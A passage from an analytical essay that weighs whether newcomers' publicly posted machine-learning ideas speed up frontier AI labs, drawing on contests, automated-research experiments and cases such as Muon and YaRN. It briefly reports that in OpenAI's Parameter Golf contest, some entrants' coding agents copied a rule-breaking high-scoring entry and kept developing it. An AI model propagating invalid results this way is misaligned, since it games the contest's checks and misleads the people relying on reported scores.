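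With only 45 pairs, a group that was really right 60% of the time could easily score 49%. The pairs also came from a part of the test set that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging. Both methods in each pair had been good enough to appear in a published comparison, so the study shows only that experts struggle to rank plausible ideas. Experts may be much better at spotting an idea that has no chance, and many newcomers' ideas could be of that sort.

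Language models trained for this task may do better. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it picked the winner in 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Models without this training did about as well as guessing. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the trained system was right 63.6% of the time. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), assembled 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards to train much smaller models on the same task.

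If such forecasts became reliable, a lab could screen untested ideas easily, and an untested idea would be worth more to it than it is now. An accuracy of 64% on close contests would help a lab decide which experiment to run first, but it would still have to run the experiment. For now, the evidence supports leogao's point that an unproven idea is worth little. Specialists did little better than chance, so a newcomer's own sense that an idea is powerful should hardly change the estimate of whether it will work.

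### Gains that grow with scale

A small experiment can also miss a good idea, because some improvements help more in larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations were responsible, they removed them one at a time from a small Transformer.

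The researchers measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 50 units of computation to match what the old method achieves with 100, the gain is 2. Most of the individual changes they tested had gains below 2. Combining the tested changes, including the move to the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because some of the benefits overlapped. An idea that saves 20% of computation on its own may therefore save a lab less, because the lab's existing improvements already provide some of the same benefit.

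The move to the Transformer behaved differently from the rest. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, and found that its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. This happens when the new method improves faster as computation increases. If the old method's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computation, and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−b), then

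> compute-equivalent gain = k × C^(1 − a/b),

where k is a constant. When a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the gain keeps growing. For example, if a is four-fifths of b, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, and 100,000 times as much computation makes it ten times larger. A method that only broke even in a newcomer's test would then cut a lab's computing bill by 90%.

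Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two innovations of this kind account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct at 2023 computing levels, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The earlier rule came from OpenAI, a leading lab, and later work traced its error partly to the small models used in the original experiments.

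The 88% depends on choosing the LSTM as the starting point and on a long extrapolation, since the largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters. Their evidence that most changes give a roughly constant gain comes from the same small models, so some of those changes might behave differently at full size.

If the broad picture is right, most ideas that work give a small gain that a small test can detect, but a very few give a large gain that a small test may not detect. An outsider would find these rare ideas hard to recognise, because showing that an advantage grows with scale requires training models of several sizes. A newcomer who had one would probably have a theoretical argument for it but unremarkable test results.

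### What a small test is worth

Suppose that 5% of untested ideas work at scale, and that a small test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. Of 1,000 ideas, 50 work, and 40 of them pass. The other 950 don't work, but 190 of them pass as well. The chance that an idea works, given that it passed, is

> 40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%.

An idea that passes is more than three times as likely to work as it was before the test, but five in six of the ideas that pass are still useless. An idea that fails has only a 10 in 770 chance of working, or 1.3%. If the ideas that passed went through a second test that was equally good and fully independent, 32 working ideas and 38 useless ones would pass again, so an idea that passed both tests would have a 46% chance of working. Repeating the same experiment in the same code helps much less, because a flaw in the code that favoured the idea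 the first time will favour it again.

Running the same arithmetic backwards gives a rough check on the 5%. Most of the changes that Zhao and colleagues examined had passed their inventors' own tests, and two of 19 held up. If those earlier tests were about as reliable as the one above, roughly 3% of untested ideas work. The strict count of one in 19 gives about 1%, and the generous count of seven gives about 13%. These estimates are for researchers who publish, and the figure for newcomers is probably in the lower part of that range or below it.

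A failed small test is weaker evidence against an idea if some ideas help only at scale. Suppose that 10 of the 50 working ideas help only at scale and pass a small test no more often than useless ideas do. Then 16 working ideas fail instead of 10, and the chance that a failed idea works rises from 1.3% to 2.1%. That is still low, but half of those 16 ideas help only at scale, and any large gains the test missed are in that half.

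The assumption that only 20% of useless ideas pass is probably too optimistic for most newcomers' experiments. Someone who trains one ordinary model and one modified model, and counts any higher score as a pass, will pass half of all changes that make no difference. If every useless idea made no difference, a pass would raise the chance that an idea works from 5% to less than 10%, even if the test never missed a working idea. Trying several versions and reporting the best makes false passes more likely. With ten independent tries at a 20% false-pass rate, a useless idea passes at least once 89% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence that the idea works.

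How good a change looks also depends on what is measured. Sigmoid Attention, the worst of the 19 changes, ended training with a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but scored 16 points lower on the tests. A newcomer who looked only at the loss might have thought it nearly as good as the standard method and recommended it for some other advantage, such as speed.

Some newcomers can afford to rent the chips for a better experiment. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs took about 16 hours on eight AI chips, so running a baseline and a modified model three times each would take about 770 chip-hours. Most newcomers, though, will probably stop at a single run of a much smaller model.

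## Whether a frontier lab would notice and use the idea

An idea that is new and would work in large models still has no effect until someone at a lab tries it. In the May 2024 exchange, leogao doubted that many ideas get that far. Researchers hear far more proposals than they can test, so they learn to ignore any without strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. Even a person who tries hard to convince them usually fails without a reputation for being right, because most researchers are busy promoting their own plans.

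It makes sense for labs to ignore untested ideas. At the rates in the previous section's example, a lab researcher would have to try about 20 untested ideas to find one that works, compared with about six that had passed a small test. A newcomer's idea also competes for chips with proposals from the researcher's colleagues, who know what the lab has already tried.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, made a similar argument about much bigger ideas. If AI still needs a paradigm shift, he expects that someone has already proposed it but that it hasn't caught on, perhaps because nobody has shown it working or because it sounds implausible. He thinks a random person who named the right idea would probably do no harm, since random people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. He would worry more about a leading figure giving a conference keynote, an unusually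 good explainer, someone who controls research funding, or someone who publishes code that others can run right away with excellent results.

Newcomers don't give keynotes or control funding, but some explain things well and many can publish code. LawrenceC largely agreed with leogao, but made an exception for an inexpensive way to improve training that its inventor has confirmed in small or medium-sized experiments. A lab is therefore much less likely to notice an idea posted only as a description than one posted with working code and a fair comparison.

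The argument is weaker for readers who are searching for something specific. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant compared most machine learning researchers to engineers building faster trains, and a few pioneers to people trying to build the first rocket. The participant argued that a pioneer who needs better heat-resistant tiles will search obscure papers about tiles and recognise a good one without a demonstration. A researcher who had taken comfort in being ignored found this convincing. This reasoning applies best to a worked-out technical result that fills a known gap. Newcomers more often have loose proposals for improvements to existing methods, which many other people are also proposing.

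### The "nobody cares" objection

Some alignment researchers treat this neglect as a reason to publish freely, since work that nobody reads can't do much harm. Another researcher in the LessWrong discussion objected that work nobody cares about can't help with safety either, because it has to reach the people who eventually build advanced AI. Alignment also needs to recruit from the rest of computer science, and many recruits want recognition that an obscure field can't offer.

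The reply was that someone who wants to stop an AI system's values from drifting will search for work on that problem, while someone trying to cut training costs probably won't. Safety research could therefore reach the few people who need it and remain unknown to everyone else. The objector answered that fame could still matter, since some group might build unsafe AI only because it had never heard of the alignment work.

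The reply works when the safety and capabilities benefits come from different parts of the research, but less well when one finding provides both. The researcher defending the "nobody cares" view admitted that work useful for alignment is also the most likely to be useful for capabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of 100 posts are useless to everyone and 10 are useful for both alignment and capabilities. Publishing the 90 does no harm or good. The risk comes from the 10 that the author hopes people will read, so knowing that most posts get ignored is little comfort.

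The objection matters mainly for a safety project that happens to produce a capabilities finding. A newcomer who posts a faster training method isn't counting on it to make AI safer, so it isn't contradictory to expect labs to ignore it. Even for a safety project, an argument about how a system could deceive its operators may interest safety researchers even if it comes with no code, whereas people who optimise training mostly want a measured gain that they can reproduce. That difference is plausible, but we know of no study that has counted who reads and uses such posts.

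An idea that is ignored at first can still be noticed later. One participant worried about a researcher who publishes 95% of the insights behind some advance while nobody is watching, then recognises the danger and withholds the rest. By then a stranger could supply the last 5%. The defender guessed that publishing 95% would shorten the time before someone else built the advance by about 10%, and that publishing everything would shorten it by about 20%, provided there was no flashy demonstration. The defender compared such work to a software library that few people find even when it is finished. If the advance was five years away, those guesses amount to six months and a year, which isn't negligible. But they are guesses about a whole line of research, and a single newcomer's post would normally be a small part of one.

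### Papers, code and the speedrun

People who train models do use outsiders' ideas, and the NanoGPT speedrun provides unusually good public evidence of how this happens. Contestants compete to train a small language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Each new record comes with its code, which the next contestant uses as a starting point.

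METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library accounted for a factor of 6.7, ideas they substantially adapted for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for a factor of 1.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the speed-up are about 55%, 32% and 14% on a logarithmic scale. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. METR sorted the records with the help of an AI coding tool, so the boundaries between these categories are approximate, but contestants clearly picked up published work that was ready to use.

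Code can also spread ideas that no paper describes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the improvements that lowered the record time had not appeared outside the contest's code repository. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that many recent improvements to nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots, came from the same repository (quoted in Willison, 2026). A few ideas have spread much further, including the Muon optimizer, which began in the speedrun and later helped train large commercial models.

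*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) covers the speedrun up to August 2026, when it had 92 records and the training time was down to 40 seconds. The typical record improved on the previous one by only 1.2%. Contestants routinely built on each other's work. In 80 of 86 comparisons between records, the new code changed or removed at least one line from someone else's record. Anyone can enter, and a contestant with no reputation can point to a measured time instead.

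The speedrun model is so small that it's less clear how much of this matters to a frontier lab. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work, found similar gains from using contestants' methods to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but none was clearly one of the rare methods whose advantage grows strongly with scale. It also reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, doesn't expect some of the methods to work in larger models. A lab that follows the contest would still have to test the methods it found there.

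### A contest run by a frontier lab

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest is a closer test of what happens when a lab asks outsiders for ideas. From March 18 to April 30, 2026, more than 1,000 people competed to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight H100 chips, with the model and its training code together limited to 16 megabytes.

| | NanoGPT speedrun | Parameter Golf |
|---|---|---|
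| Period | May 2024 to August 2026 | March 18 to April 30, 2026 |
| Entries | No full count | 2,037 |
| Records or verified leaderboard entries | 92 | 61 |
| People | 52 credited accounts | More than 1,000 participants |
| Overall improvement | 45 minutes to 40 seconds | 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte (lower is better) |
| Share from people without lab jobs | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the Parameter Golf counts come from *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026). OpenAI verified 61 of the 2,037 entries for its leaderboard, or 3%. Some of the others still had value, since an entry had to beat the current record to get onto the main leaderboard, and later entrants often built on earlier entries that fell short.

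OpenAI asked for these entries, but its staff couldn't inspect them all by hand. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that hundreds arrived on some days, so OpenAI built an AI tool to flag entries for human review. It also reran each main-leaderboard record itself, a check that was needed because reported scores were unreliable. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 entries, nearly as many as the 61 that OpenAI verified, because the scores were so good that they suspected the models had seen the test data.

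Popularity was a poor guide too. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each of 84 techniques. A compression method called GPTQ, which appeared in 664 entries, seemed to improve scores by 0.155 bits per byte. That advantage disappeared among the 429 strongest entries, probably because GPTQ had become standard by the time the best entries arrived. The clear exception was n-gram backoff, a 1987 technique that combines the model's predictions with counts of short sequences in text. Only 28 entries used it, but it was still associated with an improvement of 0.080 bits per byte among the strongest entries. The comparison can't prove cause and effect, since entries differed in many ways at once, but it supports leogao's view that knowing which ideas are correct is the scarce part. Even with code for every technique and scores for most entries, it took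 careful analysis to find the few techniques that seemed to help.

An earlier OpenAI contest to train AI systems to play *Sonic the Hedgehog* also mostly rewarded refining existing methods. According to OpenAI's *retro contest results*, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions, and all the top results came from tuning or extending existing algorithms.

Neither contest's record shows what share of successful contestants had no job at a lab. OpenAI's write-up doesn't break participants down by employer. The speedrun credits contributors by username, and the 35 names that appear only once could belong to students or lab engineers.

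Individual cases show that people close to being newcomers can succeed. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale classmates set a speedrun record as part of a course. They cut the time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments, using chips arranged by the course staff. The co-author of a Parameter Golf field report, introduced in *openai parameter golf*, is self-taught, has no computer science degree and doesn't work at a big lab. These cases can't give a success rate, because people whose experiments all failed rarely write about them. Both cases also involved much more work than posting an idea.

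OpenAI almost certainly noticed any idea that set a record in Parameter Golf, because it reran the records. In its account of the contest, OpenAI doesn't say whether it then used any of these ideas in its own models. It praises nine leaderboard entries, some for careful tuning and others for new methods. Some of the cleverest work in the contest dealt with fitting a model into 16 megabytes, a limit that OpenAI's main models don't face.

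OpenAI says the contest was also meant to find talent, and that it did this well. Hiring is another way for newcomers' ideas to reach a lab, because new hires bring ideas they never published and can argue for them with colleagues. So if a newcomer publicly posts a weak idea, its weakness may matter less than the skill they show in testing it.

### What automated research changes

Researchers ignore untested ideas largely because testing takes time. AI agents can now write training code and run experiments for days with limited supervision, so testing takes less of researchers' time. If a lab's agents also come up with good ideas, the lab could need outsiders less. But if agents are better at testing ideas than at inventing them, the lab might start trying outside proposals that no employee had time to test.

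In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, published an experiment that bears on both possibilities. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, one based on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, working on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

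The agents did this largely with other people's ideas. Their best results relied on several public methods, including Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had posted. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to invent their own, and needed new human records to keep improving.

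The runs were also cheap. They used about 14,000 chip-hours in total, or 1.4 per run, so each run would cost roughly $4 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. If a fair trial of an idea took 50 runs, trying 20 ideas would cost about $4,200, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. If 5% of ideas work, the lab could expect to find one good idea among the 20. Larger tests would cost much more, and the 5% may not hold for this kind of idea, but the cost of a small first trial is no longer a good reason to ignore a proposal.

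Other research agents also draw on outside work by design. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) told its agents in the Parameter Golf competition to use web search as their main source for difficult design questions, with a library of other people's entries as a supplement. *ScientistOne* (2026) gave its agent the official leaderboard solutions and told it to build on them. METR found that the four speedrun records crediting an AI agent alongside a human all used existing ideas, directly or with changes, and rated none of them as deep. It added that recent human records looked much the same, and that four cases were too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

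There is some direct evidence that automated research uses outside ideas, and little so far that it replaces them. But this evidence comes from small public contests, and Prime Intellect called its own experiment a rough lower bound on what agents could do. Newer models may be better at inventing methods, which would reduce labs' need for outsiders. None of these experiments shows what a frontier lab does with its own agents.

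The agents also mostly used ideas that came with code or results. An untested forum post is more like the proposals that the agents had to invent in the novelty run, none of which worked. For now, automation probably raises the chance that labs will use a newcomer's posted code by more than it raises the chance that they will use an idea posted without code or results.

Making experiments easier to run also produces more claims to check. Most Parameter Golf entrants mentioned using coding agents, and OpenAI found that many entries were small changes to leading ones. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other entrants' agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach. A lab reading public work in 2026 therefore has better tools for testing ideas but also more bad results to sort through.

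Agents can also miss new ideas. Neither of Prime Intellect's agents reliably checked for new public entries once it was running, and the Claude agent found Contra-Muon only because the company had to restart it. The GPT-5.5 agent took about 74 hours after first testing one method to try a closely related one. Prime Intellect suggests making agents check public sources regularly. That would be easy, and a lab that did it could pick up a newcomer's code within hours of its publication.

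## Ideas from outside the labs that labs adopted

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with a small change to how Transformers compute attention, and it cited a blog post as one of the precedents. In that post, *Attention Is Off By One*, Miller (2023) proposed adding 1 to a formula that nearly every large language model uses.

Evan Miller was close to a newcomer, though one with unusual mathematical training. He sells statistics software and describes himself as a C programmer. He knew the formula's main ingredient well from graduate work on economic models of choice, but Transformers were new to him, and he says he had to read about 50 papers to understand them. He tried to write a research paper but gave up after struggling with PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks. He had no test results and asked readers to run the experiments for him, though he was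 "99.44% sure" that his change would work.

### Adding 1 to a denominator

As a Transformer processes a word, each of its attention heads gives that word and all the earlier ones a relevance score. The head turns these scores into weights and uses them to blend information from the words. The function that produces the weights is softmax:

> weight of word i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)),

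where the x's are the scores. The weights always add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something. Miller's version lets it abstain:

> weight of word i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

Suppose there are three words and each scores −5, meaning none of them matters. Softmax still gives each word a third of the head's attention. With the extra 1, each gets 0.7%, and the head contributes almost nothing. If all three score +5, each gets 33% under either formula.

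Miller wanted to make models easier to compress. Language models produce a few internal values vastly larger than the rest, which make it hard to store the model's numbers in fewer bits without losing accuracy. Researchers at the chip company Qualcomm had found that over 97% of these extreme values occurred at spaces and punctuation marks. They traced the problem to softmax, because attention heads with nothing to add were attending to uninformative tokens. They proposed two remedies, but Miller advised his readers to ignore both and use his.

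OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a slightly different formula, with a learned number s for each attention head:

> weight of word i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

When s is 0, e^s is 1 and this is Miller's formula. Training can raise s in heads that should often output little and lower it in the others. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds 2,304 parameters to a model with 117 billion. OpenAI describes the design as similar to "off-by-one attention and attention sinks", and cites Miller for the first and a paper by researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere for the second.

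OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the models with and without the change, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The citation also doesn't prove that OpenAI's engineers got the idea from Miller. They could have developed it themselves and then cited the closest public work.

### Whether the idea was new

PyTorch, the library Miller had been struggling with, had included his fix since 2019, but he wrote that, as far as he could tell from his reading, nobody had thought to try it. PyTorch's standard attention module has an option called add_zero_attn, which adds an entry made of zeros to the keys and values. A key determines a word's score, and a value is the information the word contributes. A key of zeros always scores 0, and e⁰ is 1, so the entry adds 1 to the denominator. Its value is also zeros, so it contributes nothing to the blend. Towhee, another open-source library, includes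 the same step.

Miller's post therefore resembles the ideas Millidge described, which people thought were new although they had been public for years. Miller might not have found the option through a literature search, because its documentation is one line that doesn't mention softmax or abstaining. The option's existence is also weak evidence that anyone at a lab had this use in mind. The post explained what the extra 1 was for, which may have been new to some readers at labs even though the code was old.

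Other people were close to the explanation. Researchers studying BERT, an early Google language model, had reported in 2019 that attention heads seemed to attend to punctuation as a way of doing nothing. Besides the Qualcomm group, at least one other team was working on the problem in the summer of 2023. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) came out about two months after Miller's post.

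Xiao and colleagues wanted a chatbot to keep working through very long conversations. When they discarded the oldest tokens to save memory, the models broke down. On one long book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, a measure of prediction error, jumped to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones brought it back to 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks worked nearly as well. The models had learned to put unneeded attention on the start of the text, which the team called an attention sink.

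The team then trained three models with 160 million parameters each. One used ordinary softmax, one used Miller's formula, and one was trained with a special token at the start of every text to serve as the sink. The table shows each model's perplexity (lower is better) on long text.

| Starting tokens kept | Ordinary softmax | Miller's formula | Learned sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
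| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

Xiao and colleagues say Miller's formula gave a slight improvement, but it did worse than ordinary softmax in two of these three settings. The learned token worked much better. The experiment didn't test Miller's own prediction, which was about extreme values and compression.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) came closer to testing that, using models with about 60 million parameters. One version gave each head an extra entry with a learned key and a value fixed at zero, similar to OpenAI's design. The share of heads that attended heavily to the first token fell from 18% to zero, and the extreme values disappeared. The loss barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.72. So the evidence partly supports Miller's diagnosis but gives little reason to think the change makes a model more capable. Owen and colleagues reported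 in 2025 that similar learned entries don't reliably prevent extreme values, so even the benefit for compression is uncertain.

People have since disagreed about the credit. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account from Xiao's side, claims that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to the attention-sink research. OpenAI's own wording only mentions a similarity and cites both sources. The account also notes that OpenAI's version is simpler than a sink token, because the learned number is the same whatever the current word is.

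We think Miller's post probably sped up OpenAI's change very little. Xiao's research, which began that same summer during an internship at Meta, supplied the experiments and a better-performing fix. Without the post, other researchers would still have had the diagnosis and a tested fix by the end of September 2023. The post could have saved a reader at most about two months, on a change that has not been shown to affect what models can do.

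Even the choice of remedy remains open. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that their alternative beats both ordinary softmax and the version with a learned number. Miller had told his readers to ignore Qualcomm's two remedies, one of which was gating, but *Affine-Scaled Attention* describes a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate on the output of attention consistently improved performance.

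### Hobbyists, a speedrunner and game players

Three other ideas from outside the large labs had more practical importance. One helped models read longer texts. The first LLaMA models, which Meta released in early 2023, failed beyond about 2,000 tokens because their training had not included higher position numbers. In June 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev found a way around this while training a model at home. If the software divides every position number by four, the 8,000th token gets position 2,000, which is within the model's original range, and a little extra training lets the model adjust. Days later, another hobbyist, bloc97, posted a refinement on Reddit. It compresses the parts of the position signal that track long distances and leaves those that distinguish neighbouring words mostly unchanged. According to the post's title, this let LLaMA read more than 8,000 tokens without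 extra training.

bloc97 then worked with others on a more complete method called YaRN. Xiao and colleagues cite both hobbyists' posts, YaRN and a paper from Meta together as recent work on the problem. The Meta paper, by Chen and colleagues, contained the same basic trick as kaiokendev's post and appeared within about a week of it. OpenAI used YaRN to extend its 2025 models to 131,072 tokens.

The Muon optimizer came from Keller Jordan, the founder of the NanoGPT speedrun. At each training step, Muon evens out the proposed changes to a layer's parameters so that a few directions don't dominate. Jordan used it to set a speedrun record in October 2024, with code that anyone could run. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half the computation of the usual optimizer in its experiments, and it later trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon.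 Jordan was not a newcomer, since he had already published machine learning research. OpenAI hired him soon after the record.

The most consequential of the three ideas came from the least experienced group, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2020, they noticed that the model solved arithmetic problems more often when they had a character explain the solution one step at a time, and they shared examples online. In January 2022, Google researchers published a systematic study of the same effect and called it chain-of-thought prompting. Long step-by-step reasoning later became the basis of models such as o1.

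| Idea | Experience of whoever proposed it | Test offered | Delay | Others who were close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with an added 1 | Skilled programmer, new to Transformers | None | 24 months to OpenAI's release | Qualcomm, Xiao and colleagues |
| Position scaling | Hobbyists with technical skill | Working models and code | About 11 months to DeepSeek-V2, which used YaRN | Meta, within about a week |
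| Muon | Published researcher | Speedrun record with code | 4 months to Moonshot AI's report | Academic work on related optimizers, some of it years older |
| Step-by-step prompting | Game players | Examples of conversations | About 18 months to Google's paper | Researchers training models on worked solutions |

Each delay runs from the first public post of an idea to the first clear sign that a large developer used or seriously studied it. Labs may have used the ideas earlier without announcing it.

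Muon had the strongest evidence and the shortest delay before adoption, while Miller's untested post had the longest delay. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with leogao's claim that researchers respond to results. In all four cases, other people were working on something similar. Meta had the same position scaling trick at almost the same time as kaiokendev, so it can't have learned much from his post, although it may have learned more from bloc97's refinement.

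The game players are the best example of true newcomers with a powerful idea. We know of no evidence that Google's researchers got the idea from them. If the researchers didn't, the players' posts didn't speed anything up, even though the idea was new and very useful. Anyone who judges the posts only by how important the idea became will overestimate the harm they did.

We also know about these cases only because the ideas became famous. Nobody keeps a list of the Reddit posts from June 2023 whose ideas for handling long texts were never adopted.

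### Where 36 adopted innovations came from

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides a more systematic record for two large open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The developers had either used each innovation or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. For each one, Barnett estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments required and how powerful the hardware was.

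Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. Barnett found that about half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100 chips. The original Transformer paper needed only one machine with eight chips of a much older type. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to show that it still worked. Some of the nine still needed thousands of chips to test the speed.

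GPT-2's training took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, and eight H100s can perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. By our count, only 13 of the 36 innovations have recorded figures within both limits, including the Transformer, the AdamW optimizer and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the full GPT-2 budget would take about a week on eight H100s and cost about $4,200 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

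A determined newcomer could therefore afford experiments on the scale of those behind many past breakthroughs. But the estimates leave out failed attempts and preliminary work, so the inventors probably spent more than their papers show. The estimates also leave out later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, the typical project in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

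Outsiders didn't dominate the list, even though the experiments took little compute. Barnett labels 29 of the innovations as industry work and 7 as academic. The industry group breaks down by the authors' employers as follows.

| Where the authors worked | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI | 19 | Transformer, Chinchilla scaling laws |
| Microsoft or Nvidia | 6 | ZeRO, tensor parallelism |
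| Smaller companies | 4 | Rotary position embedding |
| Universities | 7 | AdamW, FlashAttention |

Between 11 and 17 of the 36 innovations (31% to 47%) came from outside the frontier labs, depending on whether Microsoft and Nvidia count as frontier labs. Outsiders therefore matter, but these were professional researchers. The closest to newcomers were probably doctoral students, such as Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, who had been publishing in the field for several years. LLM.int8(), in the top row, also had a doctoral student as its lead author.

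The count probably understates the contribution of people without institutions. Barnett points out that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. The catalogue also omits YaRN, which DeepSeek used to extend that model's context. Another entry credits Meta researchers with raising the base frequency of the position signal in September 2023, but bloc97 had changed the same number in a Reddit post about three months earlier. A list based on published papers credits Meta whether its team learned from the post or worked it out independently.

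### How many papers lie behind the list

The catalogue lists only ideas that labs adopted, so it shows where those ideas came from but not what share of all ideas they make up.

A rough figure for published work is possible. The three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted more than 30,000 papers between 2017 and 2024. Dividing the 36 innovations by 30,000 papers gives

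> 36 / 30,000 = 0.12%, or about 1 in 830.

This rate is too low for ideas about language models, because many of those papers dealt with images, robots, pure theory and other subjects. If one paper in ten proposed something a language model developer could use, the rate would be 36 in 3,000, or 1.2%. The catalogue also covers only pretraining and two families of open models. If large developers have adopted five published ideas for every one in the catalogue, the rate rises to 6%. But including the many papers that never appear at these conferences would lower it again.

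The adoption rate for published papers was therefore probably between 0.1% and 6%. This rate covers every step from publication to use, so it already includes the chance that an idea works and shouldn't be multiplied by it again. It doesn't measure how much sooner the labs had each idea because someone published it.

The rate for outsiders should be lower than the average. If people outside the large companies wrote 80% of the 3,000 relevant papers, their 11 innovations would come from 2,400 papers, a rate of 0.5%, and the large companies' 25 would come from 600 papers, a rate of 4%. The 80% is a guess, and part of the gap would exist because the companies tend to use their own work. Still, the two rates would be equal only if outsiders wrote less than a third of the relevant papers, which is implausible in a field with so many university researchers.

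Rates from published papers are a rough upper limit for newcomers, so even the middle figure of 0.5% for outsiders is probably too high for a newcomer's forum post.

### Whether safety research has leaked useful ideas

Newcomers to AI safety worry more specifically that work meant to make AI safer will also make it more capable. In a reply to Leake, LawrenceC claimed that "very few (if not zero)" capabilities insights had come from alignment work. He invited Leake to name a few examples, or to have a trusted third party check them if they were too dangerous to publish.

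He also anticipated some replies. The alignment community is small, so it might have produced few capabilities insights because it has produced little of anything. Alignment researchers may also be more skilled than average, in which case a high number of useful ideas per person would reflect their ability rather than a danger particular to alignment research. He added that some research labelled "alignment" is really capabilities research, so the count depends partly on who labels it.

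Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most important candidate. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, led the 2017 paper that made the method practical for modern neural networks. He worked on it because he wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, came out that November.

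Critics argued that RLHF attracted a lot of money to AI development by turning language models into products people wanted to use. Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay, arguing that RLHF was not very important to the usefulness of models at the time, because training them to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as the method became more valuable, someone else was more certain to develop it. He thought avoiding RLHF might only have hidden what models could do, so that progress would have come later but more suddenly. He also denied that work on RLHF was automatically good for safety.

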